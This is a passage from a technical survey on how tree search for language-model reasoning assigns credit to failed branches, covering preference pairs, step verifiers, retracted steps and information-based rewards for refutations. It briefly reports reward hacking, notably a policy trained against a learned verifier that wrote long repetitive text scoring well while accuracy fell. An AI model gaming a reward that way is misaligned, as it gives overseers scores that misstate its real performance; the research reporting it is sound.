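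Which failed branch was penalised mattered about as much as any of these changes. The final system penalises the wrong solution that the policy wrote with the most confidence. The average was 62.09% when a random wrong solution was penalised instead, and 61.90% with the least confident one. The paper's explanation is that confident mistakes reveal systematic errors, whereas hesitant ones are mostly noise. The differences are only about one point on one small model, so they support this explanation only weakly.

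*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that shop on a simulated website, do household chores or run simple science experiments in text-based worlds. Each branch runs until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit, and the environment then returns a reward. If the reward is zero, the program stops exploring from the new steps on that branch but keeps them in the training data with a low value. One failed attempt therefore closes a branch and labels it. If the agent would succeed from a given step half the time, its first attempt has a 50% chance of closing that step.

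For earlier steps, Lin and colleagues take the best result below the step instead of the average:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is any immediate reward, *s′* is the next position, *a′* ranges over the actions tried there, and *γ*, set to 0.9, slightly discounts more distant values. A poor continuation can't lower the value of a step that also has a good one. But this doesn't help the steps on a closed branch, since the search has tried only one continuation from each.

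The program then rescales each tree so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Shopping tasks can earn partial rewards, so a branch that earned 0.5 may end up near 0 because nothing else in its tree did worse.

Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026), in *TSBPO*, avoid unfinished branches by running every new one to the end of the task or to the action limit. They also allocate extra rollouts very differently from Lin and colleagues. Their program finds situations from which every attempt so far has ended the same way, estimates the chance that another attempt would end differently, and runs at least four more attempts from each situation it selects. It can therefore retry a situation that has produced only failures.

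The estimate uses counts of successes and failures, so one failure and sixteen failures give different estimates. But the counts affect only where the program samples. A branch's credit is its average observed reward minus the mean for it and its siblings. If one of five siblings averages 4 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.8, so the successful branch gets +3.2 and each of the others gets −0.8.

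A second source of credit is a comparison of actions taken after the same observation in the same task, even on different branches. A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 81.07% of 3,000 shopping attempts with both sources and 75.93% without the second. The 95% interval for the gap is about 2.5 to 7.8 points, but it accounts only for the choice of test tasks. Yu and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the gap may be due to chance in training. They did not test the effect of the sibling comparison separately, and their estimates of where new attempts would end differently were too high on the shopping tasks.

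The four rules differ most on Y when applied to the tree of eight answers. The last row uses only the sibling comparison and assumes rewards of 0 and 1.

| Rule | X | Y | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues: global plus local advantage | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues: sign of the value after backup | positive | positive | positive | negative or 0 |
| Lin and colleagues: best answer below, ignoring the discount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
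| Yu and colleagues: average minus the siblings' mean | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Y is viable because a correct answer lies below it. Two of the four rules give it a good value for that reason, and the other two penalise it because X does better. Either approach can suit a policy, which should choose X. But a verifier trained to identify dead branches would wrongly learn from Y's negative credit that Y is dead. None of the rules rewards a failed branch for what it ruled out, so a sound test that refutes explanation A would earn no credit for doing so.

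### How pruned thoughts become dispreferred examples

Preference pairs keep only the order of the values and drop the numbers. Zhang and colleagues' *Chain of Preference Optimization* labels the thoughts on the path the search chose as preferred and all of their siblings as dispreferred. To guide the search, the model judges each of its own thoughts by writing a short justification and then classing the thought as "likely" or "impossible" to help answer the question. The program scores these verdicts as 10 and 1 and averages several of them.

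Training on the pairs uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from preferences. For a preferred thought *w* and a dispreferred thought *l* at position *s*, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid s)}\right)$$

where *π* is the model in training, *π*ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly training penalises departures from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour *w* over *l* more than the copy did.

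This process never uses an answer key. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the search itself averaged only 39.1% on seven test sets covering question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. If the training questions were about as hard, most of the preferred paths ended in a wrong answer.

Training still raised the model's average without any search from 36.0% to 40.9%, compared with 38.3% when it trained on the chosen paths alone. The relative judgements must therefore contain useful information even when the final answer is wrong. The search took more than 40 times as long per question as the trained model. These results come from a single round of training, and repeated rounds on self-judged negatives carry further risks.

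The team also varied the share of the training data that included dispreferred thoughts. On Bamboogle, a question-answering set, accuracy was 30.4% with none and 32.0% with all of them. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the difference is about two questions. The broader comparison with training on chosen paths is better evidence, because the preference method had the higher average with all three models tested.

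Pairing entire solutions worked worse than pairing single thoughts, and even worse than ignoring the rejected ones. Two solutions from the same tree often begin with the same text, *p*. The loss then contains log *π*(*p*) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel and the model isn't trained on the opening. On Bamboogle, the shared text made up 28% of the total length. With pairs at every step, each thought in the opening is compared with an alternative at the point where it was chosen.

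### Worse than its sibling does not mean wrong

In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might propose both "10 − 4 = 6" and "13 − 9 = 4" as the first equation. Both are correct and lead to the same solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), with the steps in a different order. If the chosen path starts with "10 − 4 = 6", the training data marks "13 − 9 = 4" as dispreferred. Training then makes that step less likely, even though it is as good as the one chosen.

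Conversely, a pair can mark a dead step as the better one. "4 + 9 = 13" and "9 × 13 = 117" both lead to dead positions. If a search that never finds the answer settles on a path through the first, the pair will mark that step as better than the second.

The self-assigned scores don't prevent this. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a thought on the chosen path scores 23 and its sibling scores 32, but the sibling is still labeled dispreferred because the label depends on the path. Accuracy hardly changed when they used only siblings with lower scores, or only the lowest-scoring sibling, while keeping the number of training examples equal. They conclude that the chosen path is a better guide than the intermediate scores, but the result is equally consistent with both being noisy.

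A verifier trained only on sibling pairs can also learn which of ten continuations is best without learning whether any of them is viable. Its loss depends on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all the siblings at a position does not change the loss. The verifier may therefore be unreliable for deciding when to give up on a position, which requires judging whether any continuation is viable.

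### Pairs from Monte Carlo tree search

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, use *Q* values to choose their pairs. At each depth of the tree, they choose one parent position and compare the steps proposed from it. The step with the highest *Q* becomes the preferred example, and the step with the lowest becomes the dispreferred one. A tree ten steps deep yields ten pairs. In the tree of eight answers, the pairs could be X over Y at the first level and Y1 over Y2 at the second.

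Choosing the steps with the highest and lowest values avoids many near-ties, but the gap can still be small. On an easy problem, the two values might be 0.95 and 0.80, and the step with the lower value would become a negative example despite succeeding four times in five.

The values combine checked results with the model's own confidence. A correct final answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an unfinished solution 0. The program then adds the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model assigns to its reasoning being correct so far. An unfinished solution therefore never scores below a finished wrong one, and until a rollout below it ends, its score is only the model's confidence. This is the third treatment of unfinished branches, in which the verifier's estimate replaces the missing result. For explanation D, which was half finished when the budget ran out, the score would measure only the model's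 confidence in the first half.

Xie and colleagues also use the number of visits to soften doubtful labels. If the preferred step has *N*w visits and the dispreferred step *N*l, they set

$$\alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

and train as though the label were wrong with probability *α*. The loss reaches its minimum when *σ* of the scaled preference equals 1 − *α*. With 12 visits against 4, *α* is 0.25, so training aims for a preference of 75% and goes no further.

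This softening brings the visit count back in, but it doesn't measure how much evidence there is against the rejected step. If the preferred step has 15 visits and the rejected one has a single failed rollout, *α* is about 0.06, and training pushes almost as hard as it would if the label were certain. With 12 visits against 8, *α* rises to 0.4, although the rejected step has been tried eight times. Because the search sends more visits to steps it rates highly, a lopsided count mainly reflects its earlier preference, and a step that was unlucky once can end up with one of the firmest negative labels.

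Xie and colleagues repeat the process, searching with the newly trained policy each time, and justify this mathematically. Suppose all the pairs come from a fixed older policy that almost never writes a certain bad answer, while the current policy often does. Training may fit every pair perfectly and still leave the bad answer as likely as before, because it never appeared in a pair. If the older policy writes that answer with probability at most 0.001, their bound gives at least an 80% chance that such a failure is possible after 100 rounds. Fresh samples from the current policy include the bad answers it often gives, so training can remove them. The proof assumes that the preference labels are correct, which the *Q* values cannot guarantee.

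The method raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had supervised training by 5.9 points to 81.8% on GSM8K (primary-school word problems), by 5.8 points to 34.7% on MATH (competition problems), and by 15.8 points to 76.4% on ARC-Challenge (science questions). For tasks such as MATH, where the starting policy did poorly, the team added correct reference steps to the training, so the gain on MATH did not come from the search alone.

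### Verifiers trained on tree values

Hou and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use the tree to change the policy. Lin and colleagues use it to train a separate verifier. They attach a small network to a language model and train it to predict the *Q* value of each action, minimising the squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat q_t - q_t)^2$$

where *q* is the value taken from the tree and *q̂* is the prediction. At test time, the agent samples two possible actions at each step and takes the one with the higher predicted value.

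On household tasks in unfamiliar settings, this raised the average reward from 67.2 to 82.8 out of 100. Making six attempts and keeping the one with the highest true reward gave 69.4. In one example, the unguided agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the worktop as asked, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. The verifier had learned to give such pointless actions a low value.

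Lin and colleagues also compared three training targets for the verifier, using each resulting verifier to select data to train the agent further. Values based on the best continuation worked best, average rewards came second, and copying the final result to every step did slightly worse than average rewards. This suggests that a verifier for such tasks learns more from what a step can lead to than from how often it fails. But all three verifiers learned from the same trees, so the comparison can't show how many viable branches the program had closed after a single failure.

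*MASPRM* (2025) extends this kind of training to teams of language-model agents. A Monte Carlo tree search explores different exchanges between the agents and passes the final results back to the individual turns. The verifier learns to predict the resulting values without human step labels, then guides later searches by directing computation to promising turns and pruning others early. An undeserved low value can therefore prevent the rollouts that would have shown it to be wrong.

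### DeepSeek-R1's unsuccessful attempts

In *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper on the large reasoning model of the same name, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe trying tree search and process reward models and dropping both. Their Monte Carlo tree search divided answers into smaller parts and used a learned value model to guide the choice among them. They then trained the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

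Two difficulties stopped them. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, so they capped how far each position could expand, which risked trapping the search among mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and a model that judged partial solutions well was hard to train. They concluded that a value model trained in advance could help a search at test time, but that improving a model repeatedly through its own searches remained a major challenge.

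Their first objection to process reward models was that reasoning steps are hard to label. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and another begins, and harder to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive at scale. They also objected that a policy rewarded by a learned verifier could find ways to score well without reasoning better, and that retraining the verifier to prevent this took more resources. The team still thought such a verifier was useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

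Later experiments address some of these objections. Hou and colleagues also found that, for the same number of generated tokens, Monte Carlo tree search reached a correct answer less often than independent sampling. Their own method, which forks at uncertain tokens, found at least one correct answer for 71.0% of 500 olympiad-level problems, compared with 67.4% for independent sampling, while using slightly fewer tokens. It also needs no learned verifier, because it computes step values from checked answers that the current policy has just written.

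Wu and colleagues did improve a policy with Monte Carlo tree search, but the gain was 1.25 points on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is little evidence about results at the scale at which DeepSeek worked. Lin and colleagues argue that agents need values for individual steps because a final reward doesn't show when an agent starts going round in circles. Their results support this for tasks in which the environment reports success.

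All three answers rely on a checkable outcome. If nobody can try the repair on the faulty machine, the values would have to come from a learned verifier or the model's own judgement, and all of DeepSeek's objections to learned verifiers would apply again.

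## Steps the model withdraws within one chain of thought

When a reasoning model abandons one line of reasoning for another within a chain of thought, a verifier that scores each step has to deal with mistakes the model later takes back.

This solution to the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13 contains one such mistake:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 5, which leaves 4 and 5.
3. 4 × 5 = 20, which is not 24.
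4. Wait, 10 − 4 is 6, so 4 and 6 are left.
5. 4 × 6 = 24.

Step 2 is false. Step 3 multiplies correctly but uses the false number. Step 4 withdraws the mistake, and step 5 reaches the answer.

### The first-error convention

Developers usually label a solution by finding its first wrong step. Some then train only on the steps up to that point, which would leave steps 3 to 5 of the example out of the data. Others keep the whole solution and label every later step as wrong, because they assume later steps inherit the error. That penalises steps 4 and 5, although both are true and lead to the answer. This *first-error convention* does little harm when models write short solutions and seldom notice their own mistakes.

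Many tests of verifiers follow the same convention. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several that require the verifier to find the first error in a solution, including ProcessBench for mathematics and BIG-Bench Mistake for logic. PRMBench is more detailed and labels each step with specific types of error.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how existing verifiers judge solutions with corrected mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had wrong steps that the model later corrected. They measured how often three verifiers accepted the solutions as correct.

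| Verifier | No wrong steps | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Problem difficulty may explain some of this drop, because models reconsider their work more often on harder problems. Whether a rejection counts as a mistake depends on what the score measures. A verifier that checks whether every line is valid can reasonably reject a solution containing "10 − 4 = 5", even if the model later corrects it. But a search that uses such a verifier to choose which chains to extend may drop a chain just after the model has fixed the error.

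### When the final answer supplies the label

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* turns the first-error convention into a rule about whole solutions: a chain is correct only if every step is correct. If *y* is 1 for text that contains an error and 0 otherwise, then

$$y(\text{chain}) = \max_t\, y(\text{first } t \text{ steps})$$

The paper uses this rule to train a verifier without any step labels. A wrong final answer means that the chain contains an error somewhere, and a right one is taken to mean that it contains none. For each position *t*, the verifier estimates the probability *p*ₜ that an error has already occurred, and training compares a weighted average of these estimates with the label for the whole chain:

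$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

A small *α* puts almost all the weight on the highest estimate, and a large one weights all positions about equally. Using only the maximum would match the rule exactly, but it failed in practice because the verifier learned to predict almost no risk of error until the last step, where it could evaluate the finished solution as a whole.

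The rule and the training label conflict in the example. Under the rule, the chain contains an error from step 2 onward. But its answer is right, so training lowers the estimated error probability at every position, including the one just after "10 − 4 = 5".

The team treats right answers with flawed reasoning as label noise. To test its effect, they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a human-labelled set with flawed ones still labelled "correct". The average score on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for ordinary solutions, but a model that constantly reconsiders its work may withdraw a step in far more than 20% of its successful chains.

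*Conditional reward modelling*, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Linking Process to Outcome*, has a similar conflict. The verifier estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that the chain goes wrong at step *t* if it has not gone wrong before. The probability that the chain is still on course after step *t* is then

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

Each factor is at most 1, so *S* can never rise. Suppose the verifier sets *h* to 0.9 for step 2 of the example and 0.05 for every other step. *S* drops from 0.95 to 0.095 at the mistake and, despite the correction, ends at about 0.08.

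However, Zhang and colleagues define going wrong as entering a state from which the chain can no longer reach the right answer. Step 2 doesn't meet that definition, because the chain reached 24. For any chain with a right answer, training minimises −log *S*(*T*), where *T* is the last step. This pushes *h* towards zero at every step, including the false equation. The verifier learns where errors occur only from chains with wrong answers. Training therefore never marks a repaired mistake as an error, but if the verifier flags one anyway, the score stays low for the rest of the chain.

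The same limit applies when *h* supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward for each step is log(1 − *h*(*t*)), which is never above zero, so a retraction can prevent further penalties but can't cancel the penalty for the mistake. Even so, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with this reward used phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" more often as its accuracy rose. Their measure counts these phrases whether or not the model then corrected anything.

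### Labels that let a chain recover

An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* adapts its rule to backtracking by replacing the chain with *reasoning states*. Each state is a graph whose points are the premises and conclusions the model currently accepts, with arrows showing which points each conclusion is drawn from. A state contains an error if any point is false or does not follow from the points leading to it. When the model retracts something, the corresponding points and arrows are removed, so the state can become free of error again. In the example, step 4 removes "10 − 4 = 5" and the 20 that depended on it.

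The verifier would read the surviving reasoning as an ordinary solution without backtracking. A step that lowers the estimated error probability counts as an improvement, and one that raises it counts as a new error. The paper presents this only as a conceptual extension, with no experiment and no procedure for turning text into a graph.

The scoring would also miss bad retractions. If the model withdrew a correct step, the remaining graph would still contain no error, so the retraction would look neutral. Even with a graph with no errors, the chain may be less likely to succeed than one that never went wrong, since Feng and colleagues found that failed attempts left in the context harm later reasoning.

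Rollout labels can credit a wrong step that the policy later corrects. In the example, "10 − 4 = 5" could get a good label from a rollout that corrects the error and reaches 24.

*Reflection-aware label correction*, the method in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, removes this kind of credit. A second language model checks whether each successful rollout succeeded by explicitly revising or negating the step under evaluation. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Step 2 would lose its good label because no sound calculation gets from 4 and 5 to 24, while step 4 would keep its label because a rollout from there can finish without revising it.

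In one of the paper's examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A verifier trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6. With rollouts from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and a judge of the same size, the correction raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%. The method cannot fix some of the remaining disagreements, because it can only withdraw credit, not add it to a correct step from which every rollout fails.

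Yang and colleagues don't use rollouts for their labels. They ask OpenAI's o1 model to judge every step, giving it the reference answer and two rules for what happens after a mistake:

- *Error propagation*: a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- *Error cessation*: a step is right if it corrects the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error.

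One annotated solution has eleven steps and compares the speeds of five runners. At step 5 the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625, and in steps 6 and 7 it ranks the runners using that figure. It begins step 8 with "Wait, let's recheck", but repeats the wrong division and declares the results correct. At step 9 it gets the right value, 1.6, and reorders the runners. The judge marks steps 5 to 8 as wrong and steps 9 to 11 as right, so the failed recheck in step 8 gets no credit.

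These labels depend heavily on the judge. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's verdicts, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers could see each judge's verdict and explanation, which may have influenced their decisions. Rollout labels also depend on the model. When Yang and colleagues had two different models complete the same partial solutions, the labels agreed for only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

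For the Game of 24 solution, the rules give these labels. The rollout rows assume a policy that can notice and fix the slip.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2: "10 − 4 = 5" | Step 3: "4 × 5 = 20" | Step 4: retraction | Step 5: "4 × 6 = 24" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error, later steps kept | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Weakest link, trained on the final answer | right | right | right | right | right |
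| Conditional reward modelling, training target | right | right | right | right | right |
| Graph of reasoning states | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Rollouts, uncorrected | right | right | right | right | right |
| Rollouts with reflection-aware correction | right | wrong | unclear | right | right |
| Error propagation and cessation | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The status of step 3 is unclear under reflection-aware correction because the model retracts the subtraction without mentioning the multiplication. The judge has to decide whether correcting step 2 also revises step 3.

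### How far the benchmarks test retractions

ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the exact first error in flawed solutions and accept flawless ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so a verifier can't do well by accepting or rejecting everything. Judgments of steps after the first error don't affect the score, so a verifier that recognised every successful retraction would score the same as one that rejected every step after a mistake.

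The results therefore show how well these methods teach a verifier to find errors, but provide little evidence about withdrawn steps. All five verifiers below have about seven billion parameters.

| Training labels | Average ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Rollouts, on the public Math-Shepherd solutions | 27.8 |
| Weakest link, on the same solutions | 40.2 |
| Rollouts, on 128,000 other solutions | 30.4 |
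| The same rollouts with reflection-aware correction | 44.3 |
| The same, plus repeated relabelling | 57.4 |

In the last row, the verifier is retrained several times, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a set amount. The 27-point gain that *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports includes this stage. Reflection-aware correction alone accounts for about 14 points.

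The nearest competitor to the weakest-link method scored 38.1, and the method scored below some of the others on the two hardest of the four problem sets. The team had used ProcessBench's MATH problems to choose *α*, which may have slightly favoured the method on that set. All of these verifiers score well below o1-mini, a strong general model, which *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists at 87.9 when simply prompted to find the error.

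The gains shrink when the verifier chooses among finished solutions. With eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, reflection-aware correction and relabelling reached 75.9%, while majority voting reached 75.8%. The weakest-link verifier averaged 55.2% over three models and three sample sizes, compared with 54.2% for the next-best verifier and 50.2% for majority voting.

Conditional reward modelling did better when it guided a search. On 500 competition problems, keeping the partial solutions with the highest *S*(*t*) gave 64.1% accuracy with 100 samples, against 61.1% for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues also used their verifier as the only reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting policy solved 77.8% of the same problems, compared with 71.6% when the reward came from an ordinary process reward model and 76.2% when it came from checking the final answer.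 The policy trained with the ordinary model began to write long, repetitive text that scored well while accuracy fell. The conditional reward may have avoided this partly because no step can receive a reward above zero, so padding can't raise the total.

The reinforcement learning needed no reference answers, but the verifier had learned from solutions with known answers and labelled first errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier without the error locations, its accuracy at choosing among 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a majority vote.

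Only Yang and colleagues tested their verifier mainly on long chains in which the model often corrects itself. It picked a correct answer from 64 attempts on 81.6% of the 500 competition problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing verifier. It scored 82.8 at judging individual steps in 800 solutions, compared with 76.8 for the best existing verifier. The reference labels for the second test came partly from o1, which had also labelled the new verifier's training data, so that comparison probably favours the new verifier.

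The most informative experiment tests whether steps after the first error help train a verifier more than other labelled steps would. It compares three verifiers: one trained on complete solutions, one on the same solutions cut off at the first error, and one on cut-off solutions with enough extra ones added to match the number of labelled steps in the complete set. Choosing from 64 attempts, they reached 79.2%, 78.0% and 79.2%, respectively. With 16 or 32 attempts, the third did slightly better than the first. On 30 harder problems, the first did best, but with 64 attempts it led by only two problems.

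Labelling the later steps therefore gets more training signal from each solution, but most of its advantage on the competition problems disappears when the other verifier is trained on as many labelled steps. The experiment does not test the harsher form of the first-error convention, which labels a correct retraction as wrong during training. It also measures only the verifiers' choice of final answers, so they could still differ in how they score retractions.

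### A sound supposition that fails

A model can also withdraw a step that was never a mistake. Suppose that *x* is a whole number, 3*x* + 5 is even, and the question is whether *x* is even or odd:

1. Suppose *x* is even.
2. Then 3*x* is even, so 3*x* + 5 is odd.
3. But 3*x* + 5 is even, so *x* cannot be even.
4. Therefore *x* is odd.

Every step should get a good validity label. The branch in which *x* is even fails, and abandoning it in step 3 is correct. Step 1 differs from "10 − 4 = 5" because it only introduces a case to examine and doesn't assert that *x* is even.

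Under the first-error convention, a labeller who recognises step 1 as a supposition would mark all four steps right, but one who reads it as a claim would mark the whole solution wrong. Under error cessation, the same misreading would make only steps 1 and 2 wrong, because step 3 would still count as a correction.

Reflection-aware correction is at greater risk of mislabeling a valid step in a proof by contradiction. Any sound rollout from step 1 must reject the supposition before reaching the answer, so a judge that looks for text negating an earlier step could disqualify every successful rollout and label step 1 as wrong. To avoid this, the judge must distinguish repairing an error from completing the proof.

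Training on the final answer labels all four steps as good. Those labels are correct here, but the same method also labeled "10 − 4 = 5" as good, so it can't train the verifier to distinguish a sound supposition from a repaired mistake.

The graph of reasoning states cannot easily represent the support for the conclusion. If "*x* is even" enters the graph as a premise, the state contains a false statement until step 3 deletes it. But deleting the supposition and everything derived from it also removes the support for "*x* is odd", which follows only because the even case failed. To keep that support, the graph would have to retain the conditional statement "if *x* is even, then 3*x* + 5 is odd" after the model has abandoned the supposition.

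## Credit for what a dead end rules out

In the proof that *x* is odd, the case where *x* is even has to fail, because that failure establishes the answer. A developer may want to give a search credit when it finds a failure like this one, but failures can be useful in different ways. A failure can yield a rule that closes other branches, change the probabilities of the remaining explanations, or lead to a better final choice. It can be very useful in one of these ways and useless in another.

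### A contradiction that closes other branches

Programs that solve logic puzzles have an exact way to reuse a failure, called *conflict-driven clause learning*. Suppose a program is choosing guests from Kim, Lee, Mia and Noor under two rules:

- If Kim and Mia both come, Noor must come.
- If Kim and Mia both come, Noor must stay away.

The program invites Kim, then Lee, then Mia. The first rule now requires Noor and the second forbids her, so the branch is dead. A plain depth-first search would drop Mia and carry on. If it later tried Kim and Mia without Lee, it would reach the same contradiction.

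Clause learning works out which decisions caused the contradiction. Let *K*, *M* and *N* mean that Kim, Mia and Noor come, with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". The two rules become

$$(\lnot K \lor \lnot M \lor N) \quad\text{and}\quad (\lnot K \lor \lnot M \lor \lnot N)$$

If Noor comes, the second rule requires Kim or Mia to stay away, and if Noor doesn't, the first rule requires the same. The program therefore adds the clause ¬*K* ∨ ¬*M* to its rules. Lee played no part in the contradiction, so the program also skips back over the decision about Lee, which Phua and colleagues call backjumping. It then rules out Mia while only Kim is on the list. If the program had decided on ten other guests between Kim and Mia, this one clause would have ruled out inviting both Kim and Mia with any of the 1,024 combinations of those ten.

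The clause holds on every branch because it follows from the rules alone. A failure in written reasoning applies to another branch only if the reason for it also holds there. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, adding 4 and 9, then adding 10 and 13, leaves 13 and 23, which cannot make 24. Doing the two additions in the opposite order leaves the same numbers, so one refutation rules out both branches. It doesn't justify a general rule against adding 4 and 9, because with 1, 4, 9 and 11 the solution is (4 + 9 + 11) × 1.

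A training label can easily omit the reason a branch failed. In the experiments by Phua and colleagues, the correct action at a contradiction is "backtrack", whether the solver then returns one level or jumps back several. The label teaches the model to recognise a dead end, while the solver's code finds the decision that caused it.

### The information in a refutation

Most reasoning problems don't yield exact clauses, but refuting one explanation still changes the odds of the others. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits:

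$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the faulty machine, the starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 1.85 bits. Refuting A leaves 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 for the others and lowers the entropy to 1.46 bits, so by this measure the refutation is worth 0.39 bits.

Another measure is the *divergence* of the new beliefs *q* from the old beliefs *p*:

$$D = \sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

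Refuting A multiplies each of the other probabilities by 1/0.6, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits.

Entropy reduction and divergence have the same expected value before a test is run. The test of A has a 0.4 chance of confirming A, which would remove all 1.85 bits of entropy and produce a divergence of 1.32 bits. Averaged over the two possible results, both measures come to 0.97 bits. Ranking possible tests by expected value would therefore give the same order under either measure. But a training reward usually depends on the result that occurred, so the choice of measure can change the reward.

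Suppose a model assigns one explanation a probability of 0.9 and two rivals 0.05 each. The entropy is 0.57 bits. If a sound test refutes the favourite, the rivals rise to 0.5 each and the entropy to 1 bit. A reward for reducing entropy would deduct 0.43 bits for this refutation but add 0.57 bits for confirming the favourite. A reward based on divergence would give 3.32 bits for the refutation and 0.15 for the confirmation.

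Both rewards are risky if the model itself interprets ambiguous test results. The entropy reward would train it to read them as confirming the favourite, and the divergence reward would train it to read them as refuting the favourite.

If the trainer knows the true explanation, the reward can instead be the change in the log probability the model assigns to it. A valid refutation of A then earns 0.74 bits, whichever of B, C and D is true. If A is true, wrongly ruling it out reduces its probability to zero and makes the penalty infinite, so a trainer would have to cap the penalty.

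Information also limits how often a search can succeed. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, study tasks such as route planning, where a program can easily score a finished plan but finding the best plan is hard. If the best plan is effectively one of *N* equally likely candidates, they show that

$$P(\text{finding it}) \le \frac{I + \log 2}{\log N}$$

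where *I* is the information about the best plan that the search has gained. With 1,024 candidates, a 50% chance of success requires at least 4 bits.

Refuting candidates one at a time gains information slowly. A search that tested single plans would need 511 tests to reach a 50% chance, but nine would be enough if each excluded half of the remaining plans. A refutation that closes many branches, like the clause about Kim and Mia, can therefore be worth hundreds that each close one.

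The bound doesn't identify which step deserves the credit, though, and one of the two training methods in the same paper gives no credit to refutations. In that method, used when no fast solver is available, Astorga and colleagues train the model to reproduce the steps leading to the best plan the search found for each problem.

### The value of a better choice

Information is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea for computer reasoning in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treated each computation as an action with a cost, and valued it by how much it was expected to improve the final decision. If *o* is the result of the computation and *U*(*a*) is how good it would be to take action *a*, then

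$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \text{cost}$$

Suppose naming the true fault is worth 1, naming any other is worth 0, and tests are free and never wrong. Without a test, the best choice is A, which is right with probability 0.4. A test of A confirms it with probability 0.4, making the choice certain. With probability 0.6 the test refutes A, and the best choice becomes B, which is then right half the time. Testing A therefore raises the chance of being right from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Testing D would raise it only to 0.5, because A remains the best choice unless the test confirms D.

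A test of B also gives 0.7. It provides less information than the test of A (0.88 bits against 0.97), but the two tests are equally good for making this choice.

The table gives the credit for each possible result. The last column compares the new best choice with the old one, using the probabilities after the test.

| Result | Fall in entropy | Divergence | Gain from changing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
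| A refuted | 0.39 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.5 |
| A confirmed | 1.85 bits | 1.32 bits | 0 |
| D refuted | 0.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 0 |
| D confirmed | 1.85 bits | 3.32 bits | 1 |
| Favourite at 0.9 refuted | −0.43 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.5 |

Refuting D reduces entropy almost as much as refuting A but leaves the choice unchanged. Confirming A removes all the uncertainty but also leaves the choice unchanged, so a reward based on the decision would give no credit for either result.

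In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues applied this reasoning to Monte Carlo tree search. The usual rule for choosing what to simulate comes from bandit problems, where every trial yields a reward, so a poor result is a loss. But the result of a simulation is itself neither a gain nor a loss, because only the move the program finally makes has consequences. Hay and colleagues argued that a program should therefore choose simulations for their effect on that move, which means a simulation that ends badly can still be worth running.

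### Rewarding progress towards the answer

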